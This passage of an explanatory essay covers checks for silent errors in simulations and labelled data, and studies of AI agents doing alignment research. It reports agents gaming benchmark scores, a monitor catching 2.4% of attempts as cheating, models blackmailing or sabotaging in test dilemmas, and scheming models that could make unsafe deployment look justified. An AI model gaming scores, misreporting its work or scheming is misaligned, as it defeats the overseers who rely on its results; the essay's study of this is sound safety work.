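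Training can make the error harder to remove. Jeannot argues that a flawed result in the training data can influence the hypotheses and experiments that later models propose. A retraction notice can warn agents that look up the paper, but it does not change a model that has already trained on it.

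## Which checks catch silent errors

A false result is hard to remove once other papers and models have absorbed it, so laboratories need to catch errors before anyone builds on them. Engineers who simulate aircraft and reactors have developed checks for this over decades. They distinguish verification, which checks that a calculation follows its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes the real system being studied. Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* describes these as solving the chosen equations correctly and choosing the correct equations, respectively.

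In the honesty study, verification tests whether the script averages the 1,000 grades correctly, and validation compares the judge model's grades with experts' assessments. A study can pass one test and fail the other, for example when a script with no bugs averages the grades of a judge model that scores politeness as honesty.

Validation is easy to confuse with calibration. NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, a guide for flow simulation hosted by NASA, defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with experimental data. In an experiment by Bhave and colleagues, an agent wrote a simulation of how tritium escapes from a neutron-damaged ceramic. Adjusting the simulation's parameters to fit the measurements reduced its typical error against them from 23.1% to 9.2%. Because the lower figure comes from the same measurements used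 for the adjustment, testing how well the model predicts would require new ones.

The glossary uses "prediction" only for applying a model under conditions where nobody has validated it, and states that no formal procedure gives the accuracy of such a result. Applying a finding from a one-billion-parameter model to a model several hundred times larger is a prediction in this sense.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
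|---|---|---|
| Problem with a known answer | mistakes in the code | equations or measures that do not fit reality |
| Conserved quantity | lost or duplicated amounts | errors that leave the total unchanged |
| Grid refinement | a grid that is too coarse | wrong equations |
| Random recheck with the reference method | the average error of a proxy or surrogate | rare errors, and errors in the reference method |
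| Machine-checked proof | gaps in the reasoning | a statement that differs from the intended one |
| Plan frozen before the results | an analysis chosen for its outcome | a bad plan |
| Rerun of the code | reported numbers that the code does not produce | mistakes in the code |

Of these checks, only the random recheck can validate a result, because it is the only one that compares the result with something outside the calculation.

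### Problems with a known answer

If the chemistry script had come with one test molecule and its correct shift, a user on Ubuntu would have seen 172.4 instead of 173.2 and known that something was wrong. Roy ranks tests of this kind by rigour. The weakest is to ask an expert whether the output looks right. Stricter tests measure the error against an exact answer or check that it shrinks on finer grids. The strictest is to check that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. With a second-order method, for example, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter. Many coding mistakes make the error shrink more slowly but leave the output looking reasonable.

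Complicated equations have few exact solutions, and those often come from simplified cases in which some terms are zero, so they do not test the code for those terms. Testers avoid this problem by choosing the answer first and then changing the equation to fit it. Suppose a program solves *u*′ + *u*² = 0. The tester picks *u* = sin *x* and puts it into the left-hand side, which gives cos *x* + sin² *x*. This means that sin *x* is an exact solution of

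*u*′ + *u*² = cos *x* + sin² *x*

The tester runs the program on this modified equation and compares the output with sin *x*. The equation doesn't have to describe anything real, because the test checks only the mathematics.

Roy used this method, known as manufactured solutions, on two programs for gas flow. Both ran on five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, and both showed the second-order accuracy their designers intended. According to *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, the method can expose any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, but not mistakes that only make a program slow or likely to crash. It works best for smooth solutions, so shock waves are difficult to test, and each new physical effect in the program needs its own test.

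A test built from the program's own equations also misses any effect that the equations leave out. Bhave and colleagues' agent omitted the term for radiation damage disappearing as the ceramic heats up, apparently because the published description was ambiguous. As a result, the simulation overestimated how much tritium was trapped. Automated checks alone did not reveal the omission, and the team found it through human review and extensive testing.

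Comparing two programs with each other is a weaker check than comparing either with a known answer. Roy warns that new programs often borrow from older ones, so both can contain the same systematic error.

### Conserved quantities

Some quantities, such as electric charge, must not change during a calculation, whatever the right answer is. A program can add up such a quantity before and after each step with almost no extra computation, and any change reveals an error.

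The same idea works for data. The script that dropped long answers received 1,000 graded answers but included fewer in its average. A line of code that counted the answers going in and coming out would have caught the error immediately.

However, passing such a check proves little. The chemistry script paired its files wrongly, even though it used every file exactly once and its weights added up to 1. Wang and colleagues made their neural network's long-run error worse by forcing it to conserve total charge.

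### Grid refinement

An actual simulation has no known answer to compare with, but running it on several grids can show how much the grid matters. Suppose a simulation gives 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01 on three grids, each twice as fine as the one before. The value changes by 0.12 and then by 0.03, a quarter as much. The observed order of accuracy is

*p* = ln(0.12 / 0.03) / ln 2 = 2

If each further doubling also cuts the change to a quarter, the remaining changes add up to 0.03 / (2² − 1) = 0.01. The value on an infinitely fine grid would be 1.01 − 0.01 = 1.00. Engineers call this Richardson extrapolation.

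The extrapolation could be slightly wrong, so NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* recommends widening the estimated error by a safety factor. The factor is 1.25 with three or more grids and 3 with only two. The finest grid's error band is then

1.25 × (0.03 / 1.01) / (2² − 1) ≈ 1.2%

In the guide's example, a calculation of the pressure in a supersonic inlet, the observed order of convergence was 1.79 instead of the theoretical 2. Shocks, turbulence modelling and an uneven grid may all have contributed to the difference. The error band was about 0.1%.

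An agent that refined the grid only slightly could make the error look much smaller than it is. In the first example, the finest grid has an error of 0.01, so a grid with 10% wider spacing would have an error of 0.0121. The agent could truthfully report that refining the grid changed the result by 0.2%, although the result is off by 1%. Dividing the change by 1.1² − 1 = 0.21 corrects for the small refinement.

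Reducing the error takes more computing than estimating it. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% with a second-order method requires a grid about 3.2 times finer. In three dimensions, with time steps that shrink in proportion, the finer grid takes about 100 times as much computing.

The error band covers only the error from the grid. If a coding mistake doubled the viscosity of the fluid, the values would still converge, but to the wrong number. A manufactured solution would reveal this mistake, because the error against the known answer would stop shrinking as the grid was refined.

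### Why a surrogate has no grid to refine

Lax's equivalence theorem supports refinement for standard solvers of linear equations. It guarantees that the computed solution approaches the true one as the grid gets finer, provided that the solver's equations also approach the original equations and errors do not grow without limit from step to step. Engineers can check both conditions before they run a simulation.

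The developer of a surrogate can add parameters, training data or training time, but no general theorem guarantees that any of these brings the error to zero. *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (Duvigneau, 2026) shows how neural networks and splines, which are smooth curves joined from simple pieces, differ on four problems with exact solutions. The networks learned to satisfy an equation directly instead of imitating a simulator. The figures below are typical errors in the pressure of a gas flowing between two cylinders.

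| Parameters in the network | Network's error | Parameters in the spline | Spline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 348 | 0.000078 | 196 | 0.00012 |
| 1,204 | 0.000059 | 484 | 0.0000080 |
| 4,452 | 0.000066 | 1,444 | 0.00000061 |
| 17,092 | 0.000065 | 4,900 | 0.000000064 |

The spline's error fell by a factor of about 1,900 as its size grew 25-fold, while the network's error barely changed as its size grew 49-fold. The larger networks could probably represent a better solution, but training did not find it, because training tends to settle on a solution that no small adjustment can improve. The results also varied with the random starting values, typically by a factor of two to three. On another problem, calculating with more digits cut the error about tenfold, but making the network larger still brought little improvement. Splines, however, need an unmanageable number of parameters in problems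 with many dimensions.

The networks' errors were small enough for many engineers to accept, but nobody could have estimated them by comparing network sizes. An agent that saw almost no change between 1,204 and 17,092 parameters might conclude that the result had converged to the true value, when it had only stopped improving.

Many surrogates can produce output on any grid, which makes them look as if they could be refined like a solver. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that this can fail even on very simple problems. In their construction, a single example is enough to learn the right output at every point of the training grid. But the training data contain no information about the points in between. On a grid *m* times finer, any surrogate's mean squared error can be at least

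(*a*² / 4) × (1 − 1/*m*)

where *a* is the smallest size that the inputs can have. With *a* = 1 and a grid twice as fine, this is 1/8, and unlimited training data would not lower it. In experiments, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, also found that such surrogates failed at resolutions they had not trained on. Training on several resolutions helped, but it requires some of the expensive fine-grid data that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

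Guarantees about a surrogate's error are possible in special cases. Subedi and Tewari show that the error on a finer grid stays bounded if both the true output and the surrogate's output are smooth enough. *Stable admissible neural classes and convergent physics-informed neural networks* (2026) obtains convergence by allowing only networks that meet an extra condition that ordinary networks do not automatically meet. *PINNsur* (2026), which presents a method for equations on curved surfaces, reports that the error fell as the networks grew wider, but describes this test of convergence as purely empirical. Without a guarantee, a laboratory has to measure a surrogate's error by running the reference method on a sample of cases.

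### Correcting cheap labels with a random sample

A judge model has the same problem as a surrogate, since labelling more transcripts does not remove its bias. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models' labels lead to wrong scientific conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further right on economics than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels gave.

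The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest models for about half. Guessing would have been wrong 62.5% of the time. With GPT-4o, the researchers found an effect in 26% of the cases where there was none and missed 32% of the real effects. Some of these errors are minor, because a slight change in the labels can move a borderline result across the threshold for statistical significance. Error rates were highest near that threshold but were still substantial far from it. The models are old by late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

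Mostly accurate labels can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the error rates differ between the groups a researcher compares. Suppose two versions of a model each produce 10,000 transcripts and lie in 10% of them, and the judge catches every lie. But the judge also flags 2% of the honest transcripts from the first version and 6% from the second, perhaps because the second is more talkative. The judge labels about 98% of the first version's transcripts correctly and about 95% of the second's, but the measured rates of lying are 11.8% and 15.4%. That is a gap of more than seven standard errors between two equally honest models. Labelling more transcripts with the same judge would make this false difference look more certain.

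Prediction-powered inference corrects for such bias by measuring it on a random sample. The method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted from older work on surveys, combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones. Let *f* be the cheap label and *Y* the trusted one, with 1 for "dishonest" and 0 for "honest". The estimate is

mean of *f* over all transcripts − mean of (*f* − *Y*) over the checked sample

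The last term is the judge's average error, so subtracting it removes the bias. With *N* cheap labels and *n* checked ones, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*) / *n* + variance of *f* / *N*)

Suppose a judge model flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts as dishonest, and experts recheck 200 chosen at random. Of these, the judge flagged 22 and the experts flagged 32. The judge missed 12 dishonest transcripts and wrongly flagged 2 honest ones. Its average error is (2 − 12) / 200 = −0.05, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%.

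| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12% | ± 0.6 points |
| Experts alone, 200 transcripts | 16% | ± 5.1 points |
| Judge corrected by experts | 17% | ± 3.7 points |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest and almost certainly excludes the truth. It allows for the luck of which transcripts the laboratory collected, but not for the judge's mistakes. (The formula strictly requires the checked transcripts to be separate from the 10,000, but with only 200 of them the difference is negligible.)

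Experts working alone would need to read about 390 transcripts to reach the same precision, so the approximate labels save about half of their work. The remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small sample that experts checked. Even with unlimited approximate labels, the interval would be ± 3.6 points, and narrowing it to ± 1 point would take about 2,600 expert checks.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data from several fields. They used AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, to study whether certain chemical changes are more common in the flexible parts of proteins. They needed 316 trusted labels to establish the link, compared with 799 without the predictions. For a question about gene activity, they needed 764 labels instead of 900. In every application, the interval based on predictions alone did not contain the true value.

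The correction depends on three assumptions:

- The checked cases are a random sample of the ones the laboratory cares about. If an agent picks 200 short transcripts because they are quicker to read, it measures the judge's error on short transcripts.
- The judge has not learned from the checked cases. If a developer rewrote the judge's instructions until they worked on those 200 transcripts, its error there would be too small.
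- The experts are right. The method moves the estimate towards the experts' labels, so if a lie fools the experts too, it remains in the result.

Even when these assumptions hold, a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If the judge makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 transcripts, a sample of 200 will contain no serious mistakes 82% of the time. The formula would then treat the judge as perfect, although 200 checks without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%.

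Inaccurate labels from the judge can also make the estimate less precise. If the judge were wrong on 20% of transcripts, with as many false alarms as misses, the corrected interval would be wider than the one from the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a version of the correction that adapts to the quality of the judge's labels.

Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections. Both brought false positives down to the intended rate, but they increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Wider intervals make an effect harder to establish, and the only remedy is more trusted labels. Using 100 human labels alone produced fewer false positives than mixing human and model labels without a correction.

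### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument rather than a sample of steps. The author writes the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. The result does not depend on whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, or on how plausible it looks.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

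Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. A formal statement about 3-SAT needs definitions of the problem, an algorithm and running time. A careless definition that let an algorithm do unlimited work in one step would make the theorem true but worthless. Mathematicians can usually rule this out by reading the statement and its definitions, which tend to be far shorter than the proof. The simpler proofs are further evidence in this case, because people can follow them without Lean.

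A correct theorem can also mislead a reader who forgets its assumptions. Many papers proved that some other problem is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Those proofs are still valid and would pass a proof checker, but they no longer give any reason to think that the other problem is hard. An agent that had copied the conclusion into its notes without the assumption would now hold an unsupported belief and have no way of noticing.

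Formal proofs can help with research code too. A proof that the honesty script uses each answer exactly once would have ruled out the error with the long answers. But no one knows how to state in Lean that the score measures honesty.

### Frozen plans and reruns

Other checks concern how the research was done. One is a frozen plan, which fixes the hypothesis, data, model, prompt and analysis before anyone sees a result. Anthropic used frozen plans in its study of AI agents doing alignment research.

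Without a plan fixed in advance, a researcher can pick the combination of model and prompt that gives the desired answer. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a statistically significant result. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 69.7%. Committing to GPT-4o and one prompt in advance prevents this selection but doesn't make the labels any better, so the researcher would still find a false effect about 26% of the time. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend fixing several combinations in advance and reporting the results of all of them.

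A frozen plan works only if the agent cannot change it. Bhave and colleagues' agents sometimes ignored written instructions during long sessions, even though the instructions were still in the project's files. The team recommends using software to reject any submission that breaks an essential rule. The team also keeps the raw session logs, because the agents' summaries left out or obscured important decisions.

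Rerunning the code behind each claim catches invented numbers, results from an outdated version of the program and unrecorded steps that the agent did by hand. The audit by Luo and colleagues showed that reviewers also benefit from having the files needed for this. A pipeline can also prevent some of these errors. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a ten-stage system that reviews medical studies and combines their results. The system copies estimates into the manuscript directly from the statistical output, so the language model cannot invent them.

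A rerun repeats any mistake in the code. Lin and Yeh's system has a similar weakness because the same model decides twice whether each study belongs in the review. They point out that agreement between the two decisions shows only that the model is consistent.

### Where to place a costly check

Counting records and rerunning code take so little effort that a laboratory can do both after every step. Expert reviews and reference calculations are expensive, so it has to choose where to use them. A check is worth its price if

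*q* × *d* × *R* > *c*

A check is worth running when *q* × *d* × *R* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the step contains an error, *d* is the share of such errors that the check catches, *R* is the extra cost of finding the error later, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a scoring script has a 5% chance of containing a serious bug, and a $200 review would catch 80% of such bugs. If the next step is a $10,000 training run that depends on the scores, the review saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400 on average, which is more than it costs. If the next step costs only $2,000, the review saves $80 on average, which is less than it costs.

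Checking more often reduces rework but costs more. Suppose a project has ten steps, each costing $1,000 and having a 5% chance of an error. An error means redoing that step and everything after it up to the next check. The figures in the table hold if each check finds every error and the redone work is correct.

| When the checks take place | Average rework | Total at $100 per check | Total at $300 per check | Total at $1,000 per check |
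|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 10 only | $2,376 | $2,476 | $2,676 | $3,376 |
| After steps 5 and 10 | $1,404 | $1,604 | $2,004 | $3,404 |
| After every second step | $738 | $1,238 | $2,238 | $5,738 |
| After every step | $500 | $1,500 | $3,500 | $10,500 |

Of these four schedules, checking every second step is cheapest when a check costs $100, checking twice is cheapest at $300, and checking only at the end is cheapest at $1,000.

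Real steps differ in how often they fail and how much depends on them. A check that takes a lot of time or compute is most useful just before a large training run or an irreversible action, and on any result that many other studies will use. If twenty projects take their data from one table, an error in the table means redoing work in all twenty. For a decision to release an AI model, *R* includes the harm that an unsafe model could do, which may be far greater than the cost of the research.

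For silent errors, *d* often matters most. Lin and Yeh's system requires a person to make or approve a decision at five points, including the choice of research question, the type of analysis and the interpretation. During screening, the person settles the cases where the model's two decisions disagree. If the model wrongly excludes a study both times, no disagreement arises, and the study is missing from every later stage. A person who also read a random sample of the excluded studies would have a chance of finding it. Lin and Yeh have not yet measured the system's accuracy, and they say it is unknown whether the human decisions improve it.

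A laboratory also has to know *q*, and random checks are the simplest way to estimate it. Checking only suspicious cases finds more errors per hour but gives a biased estimate of how common they are. One correction that Baumann and colleagues tested lets a laboratory check suspicious cases more often without this bias, as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. For example, a laboratory might randomly recheck one in ten of the transcripts where the judge was unsure and one in a hundred of the others. Counting each error found in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 100 then gives an unbiased estimate of the total.

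## What experiments with automated alignment researchers show

An agent trying to make a model more honest has to optimize a proxy for honesty, so its work is useful only if the gains carry over to situations the proxy did not cover. Anthropic published several studies in 2026 that test whether gains carry over this way, and in two of them Claude agents did the research.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

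People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task being supervised. Researchers study this problem by having a small language model, the teacher, label the training data for a larger one, the student. The goal is for the student to learn the task without learning the teacher's mistakes.

The score is called the performance gap recovered. It compares the student's accuracy with the teacher's, and with the ceiling that the student would reach if it trained on correct labels:

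performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so it scores 0.25.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment whose main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

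The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw their score each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this turned the test data into data for choosing methods, so the optimizer's curse applies to the 0.97. A fairer test applied the methods to tasks the agents had not worked on. The best method scored 0.94 at judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 at judging code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

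The team also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's judgements poorly, because they asked only for a one-letter answer. The result gives no evidence that the agents' ideas can work at that scale, though one trial of one method is only weak evidence that they cannot.

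Some entries gamed the score by getting the right answers without learning from the teacher, and Anthropic detected and disqualified them. The team had not predicted any of these tricks, although it had tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data. It had also made the test questions different from the training questions, for example by making them harder. Some of the tricks still worked because the same pattern appeared in both sets. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend that agents work on several data sets at once and that researchers test the results on new ones.

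### Ten failures and five safeguards

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment with more safeguards. The experiment covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in text that the model was only meant to process). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could use about half an hour on one GPU.

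The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the system calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is

score = (*a* × *b* × *c*)^(1/3)

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore gains nothing by learning the quirks of one benchmark and ignoring the others.

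A hidden benchmark tested for the same kind of failure with different material. The agents could not read its files, so a method that only fitted the visible benchmarks would probably do badly on it. The team also used the agents' methods to retrain models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, to find any methods that depended on a small model.

The behavioural audits used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test without a fixed set of questions. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Nobody used these ratings to select a method in the main experiments, so selection did not bias them.

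The last safeguard prevented agents from inventing a justification after seeing a good score. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper explaining its method and why it should work. The system stored the paper unchanged, and a second model rejected any method whose code differed materially from the paper's description.

The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants), and was 82% for deception. In all ten cases the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on the larger models, and the audits showed safer behaviour for almost every failure and length of conversation.

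This is much stronger evidence than the visible scores alone, but the tests were not fully independent. The team used the hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to audit. Claude models also proposed the methods, checked the code, ran the audits and judged them, so a shared blind spot could have affected several of these steps.

The check for lost abilities was also coarse. The team rejected a method only if the trained model did clearly worse on knowledge questions, arithmetic or following instructions. Some of these tests had about 200 questions, so a drop on them had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to be detected. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

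### When the score and the audit disagree

To find out whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues let one team of agents optimize for a single prompt injection benchmark. They then tested the winning method on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Use in this experiment | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | the agents optimized it | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | unseen | −11.9% |
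| Tensor Trust, hijacking | unseen | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | unseen; the hidden benchmark in the main study | 69.4% |

The method had learned to resist only certain kinds of attack, and InjecAgent happened to contain those kinds. A laboratory that relied on this one hidden benchmark would therefore have approved a method that failed on two others. The agent in the honesty study is in a similar position because it had one judge and one set of questions.

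A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Each of three eight-agent teams optimized for a different benchmark. Every team improved on the benchmark it optimized for, but its average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

Even when the agents optimized several benchmarks, their scores did not reliably predict how the model behaved in audits. In one extra run on sycophancy, the agents could train only methods that a judge considered novel. The winner closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the ordinary search, but it did worse in the audits and was barely better than the untrained model. The same restriction on power seeking left the score unchanged at 41% but made the model far safer in the audits.

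Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places in the ranking, for two of the failures. Lower ratings are safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audits came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Further gains on the benchmarks brought little or no further improvement in the audits. At the bottom of the ranking, a method with a slightly positive deception score made the model measurably more deceptive. Four methods per failure are too few to show whether improvement in the audits stops past the middle or only slows down. Small models may also have little room to improve further, regardless of what the benchmarks measure.

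An audit can also become a loose proxy once agents optimize for it. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, using Petri ratings as the score. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but made the model start refusing harmless requests, so it failed the team's check for this. Every method that scored between those two failed the same check. A model that refuses nearly everything looks very safe in an audit, and the agents would have delivered something close to that if the team had not anticipated this problem.

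### Comparisons with people and with a production model

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers proposed methods for seven failures, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human method on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human method.

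Two features of the comparison favour the agents. Their figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, so chance inflates it. The agents also saw how their ideas performed and revised them dozens of times, which the human researchers could not do. Chen and colleagues therefore read the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

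The agents' advantage also looks much larger when their best methods are compared with the average human idea rather than the best one. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

A monitor that read the agents' working notes found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, though the monitor may have missed other cases.

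In the experiment closest to real use, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score again came from a Petri audit, which was also the agent's target. The result shows that an agent can improve a leading model's score on such an audit. The experiments on small models give stronger evidence that gains carry over beyond the target, because their audit was separate from it.

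### Training on cases like the test

People led the research in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), but the results bear directly on what an agent should optimize. Earlier tests had placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases. The team tried several kinds of training data, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

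| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and reasons for it | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

On this test alone, the last two rows look equally good. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it, because the model no longer fails the test. The model trained on advice did better on a wider assessment, even though its training data looked much less like the test. In its training conversations, the user had to make the difficult choice and the model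 only discussed it.

The quality of the advice mattered. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of 1%. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the data taught the model reasons for acting well, which apply in more situations than examples of good behaviour do.

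Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably had a similar effect. In one experiment, they lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and even the wider assessment covers a limited set of situations.

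An agent that saw only the score on the dilemmas would have had no reason to prefer the advice. It might well have chosen the similar dilemmas, since they are the more obvious way to improve that score.

### Choosing which research to do

In all these studies, people decided which problem was worth solving and how to measure it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can make part of that judgement. Its benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, and the model has to predict which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

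The other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing, and Fable 5's result may also be partly luck. On 92 pairs, scores from guessing typically vary by about five percentage points, so the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more computing for reasoning, which is some evidence of real ability. It was the only model that improved with more computing both when it compared two proposals and when it scored them one at a time.

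The right answers are uncertain. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, about chance. After discussing their disagreements in pairs, they agreed on 68% of the judgements they felt strongly confident about. The 77% comes from pairs of proposals that also had a clear difference in score. The benchmark therefore contains the easier choices, and on a typical pair the experts might do little better than the models.

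A commenter on the forum announcement of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and argued that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred experiment would have been more informative. Some of the models' mistakes came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

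Together, the experiments support using agents to reduce failures that people can already measure, as long as several tests that the agents can't access confirm the improvement. They provide much less evidence about research whose results are hard to judge, and none about failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark, because an agent would have no score to improve.

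## The argument that automated alignment research could mislead

Agents can already reduce failures that a benchmark measures, but deciding whether to release a powerful model depends on a wider judgement about whether it is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could make a wrong judgement look well supported.

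They consider a plan in which a company uses many copies of its current model, Agent N, to work with human researchers on aligning the next model, Agent N+1. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. At first, people set the targets and put the assessment together. Later, agents also invent the measures, propose research directions and write the assessment, and people review the work much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant.

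This plan could fail because Agent N sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align its successor. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and assume that the agents do not sabotage anything. Their argument then rests on five premises:

1. Researchers can measure the alignment of an advanced model only through proxies.
2. Human judgement of what those proxies show is systematically flawed.
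3. Errors in agents' research are harder to spot than errors in human research.
4. Combining many results into one assessment requires knowing how their errors correlate.
5. It is not safe to wait for deployment to reveal the mistakes.

If all five are true, a company could be confident that a dangerous model is safe. The argument shows how this could happen, but it gives no estimate of how likely it is.

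### What proxies can show

A team that wants a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment can't be measured this directly, because nobody can safely test what a model would do with real power. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

The premise is too strong for today's models. The alignment researcher Jan Leike points out that developers also learn from researchers' investigations and from the millions of people who use the models every day. But everyday use mostly shows how a model behaves when it can do little damage, so it is still a proxy for how the model would behave with real power.

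One forum commenter, who works on verification and validation of AI systems that act in the physical world, thinks researchers can measure more than the argument suggests. They can list the situations that matter, record how many the tests have covered, and check whether the model behaved acceptably in each. When a test reveals a new kind of failure, they add it to the list. The commenter admits that nobody can prove such a list complete, and that it helps least when a model behaves differently because it is being measured.

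### How reliable human judgement is

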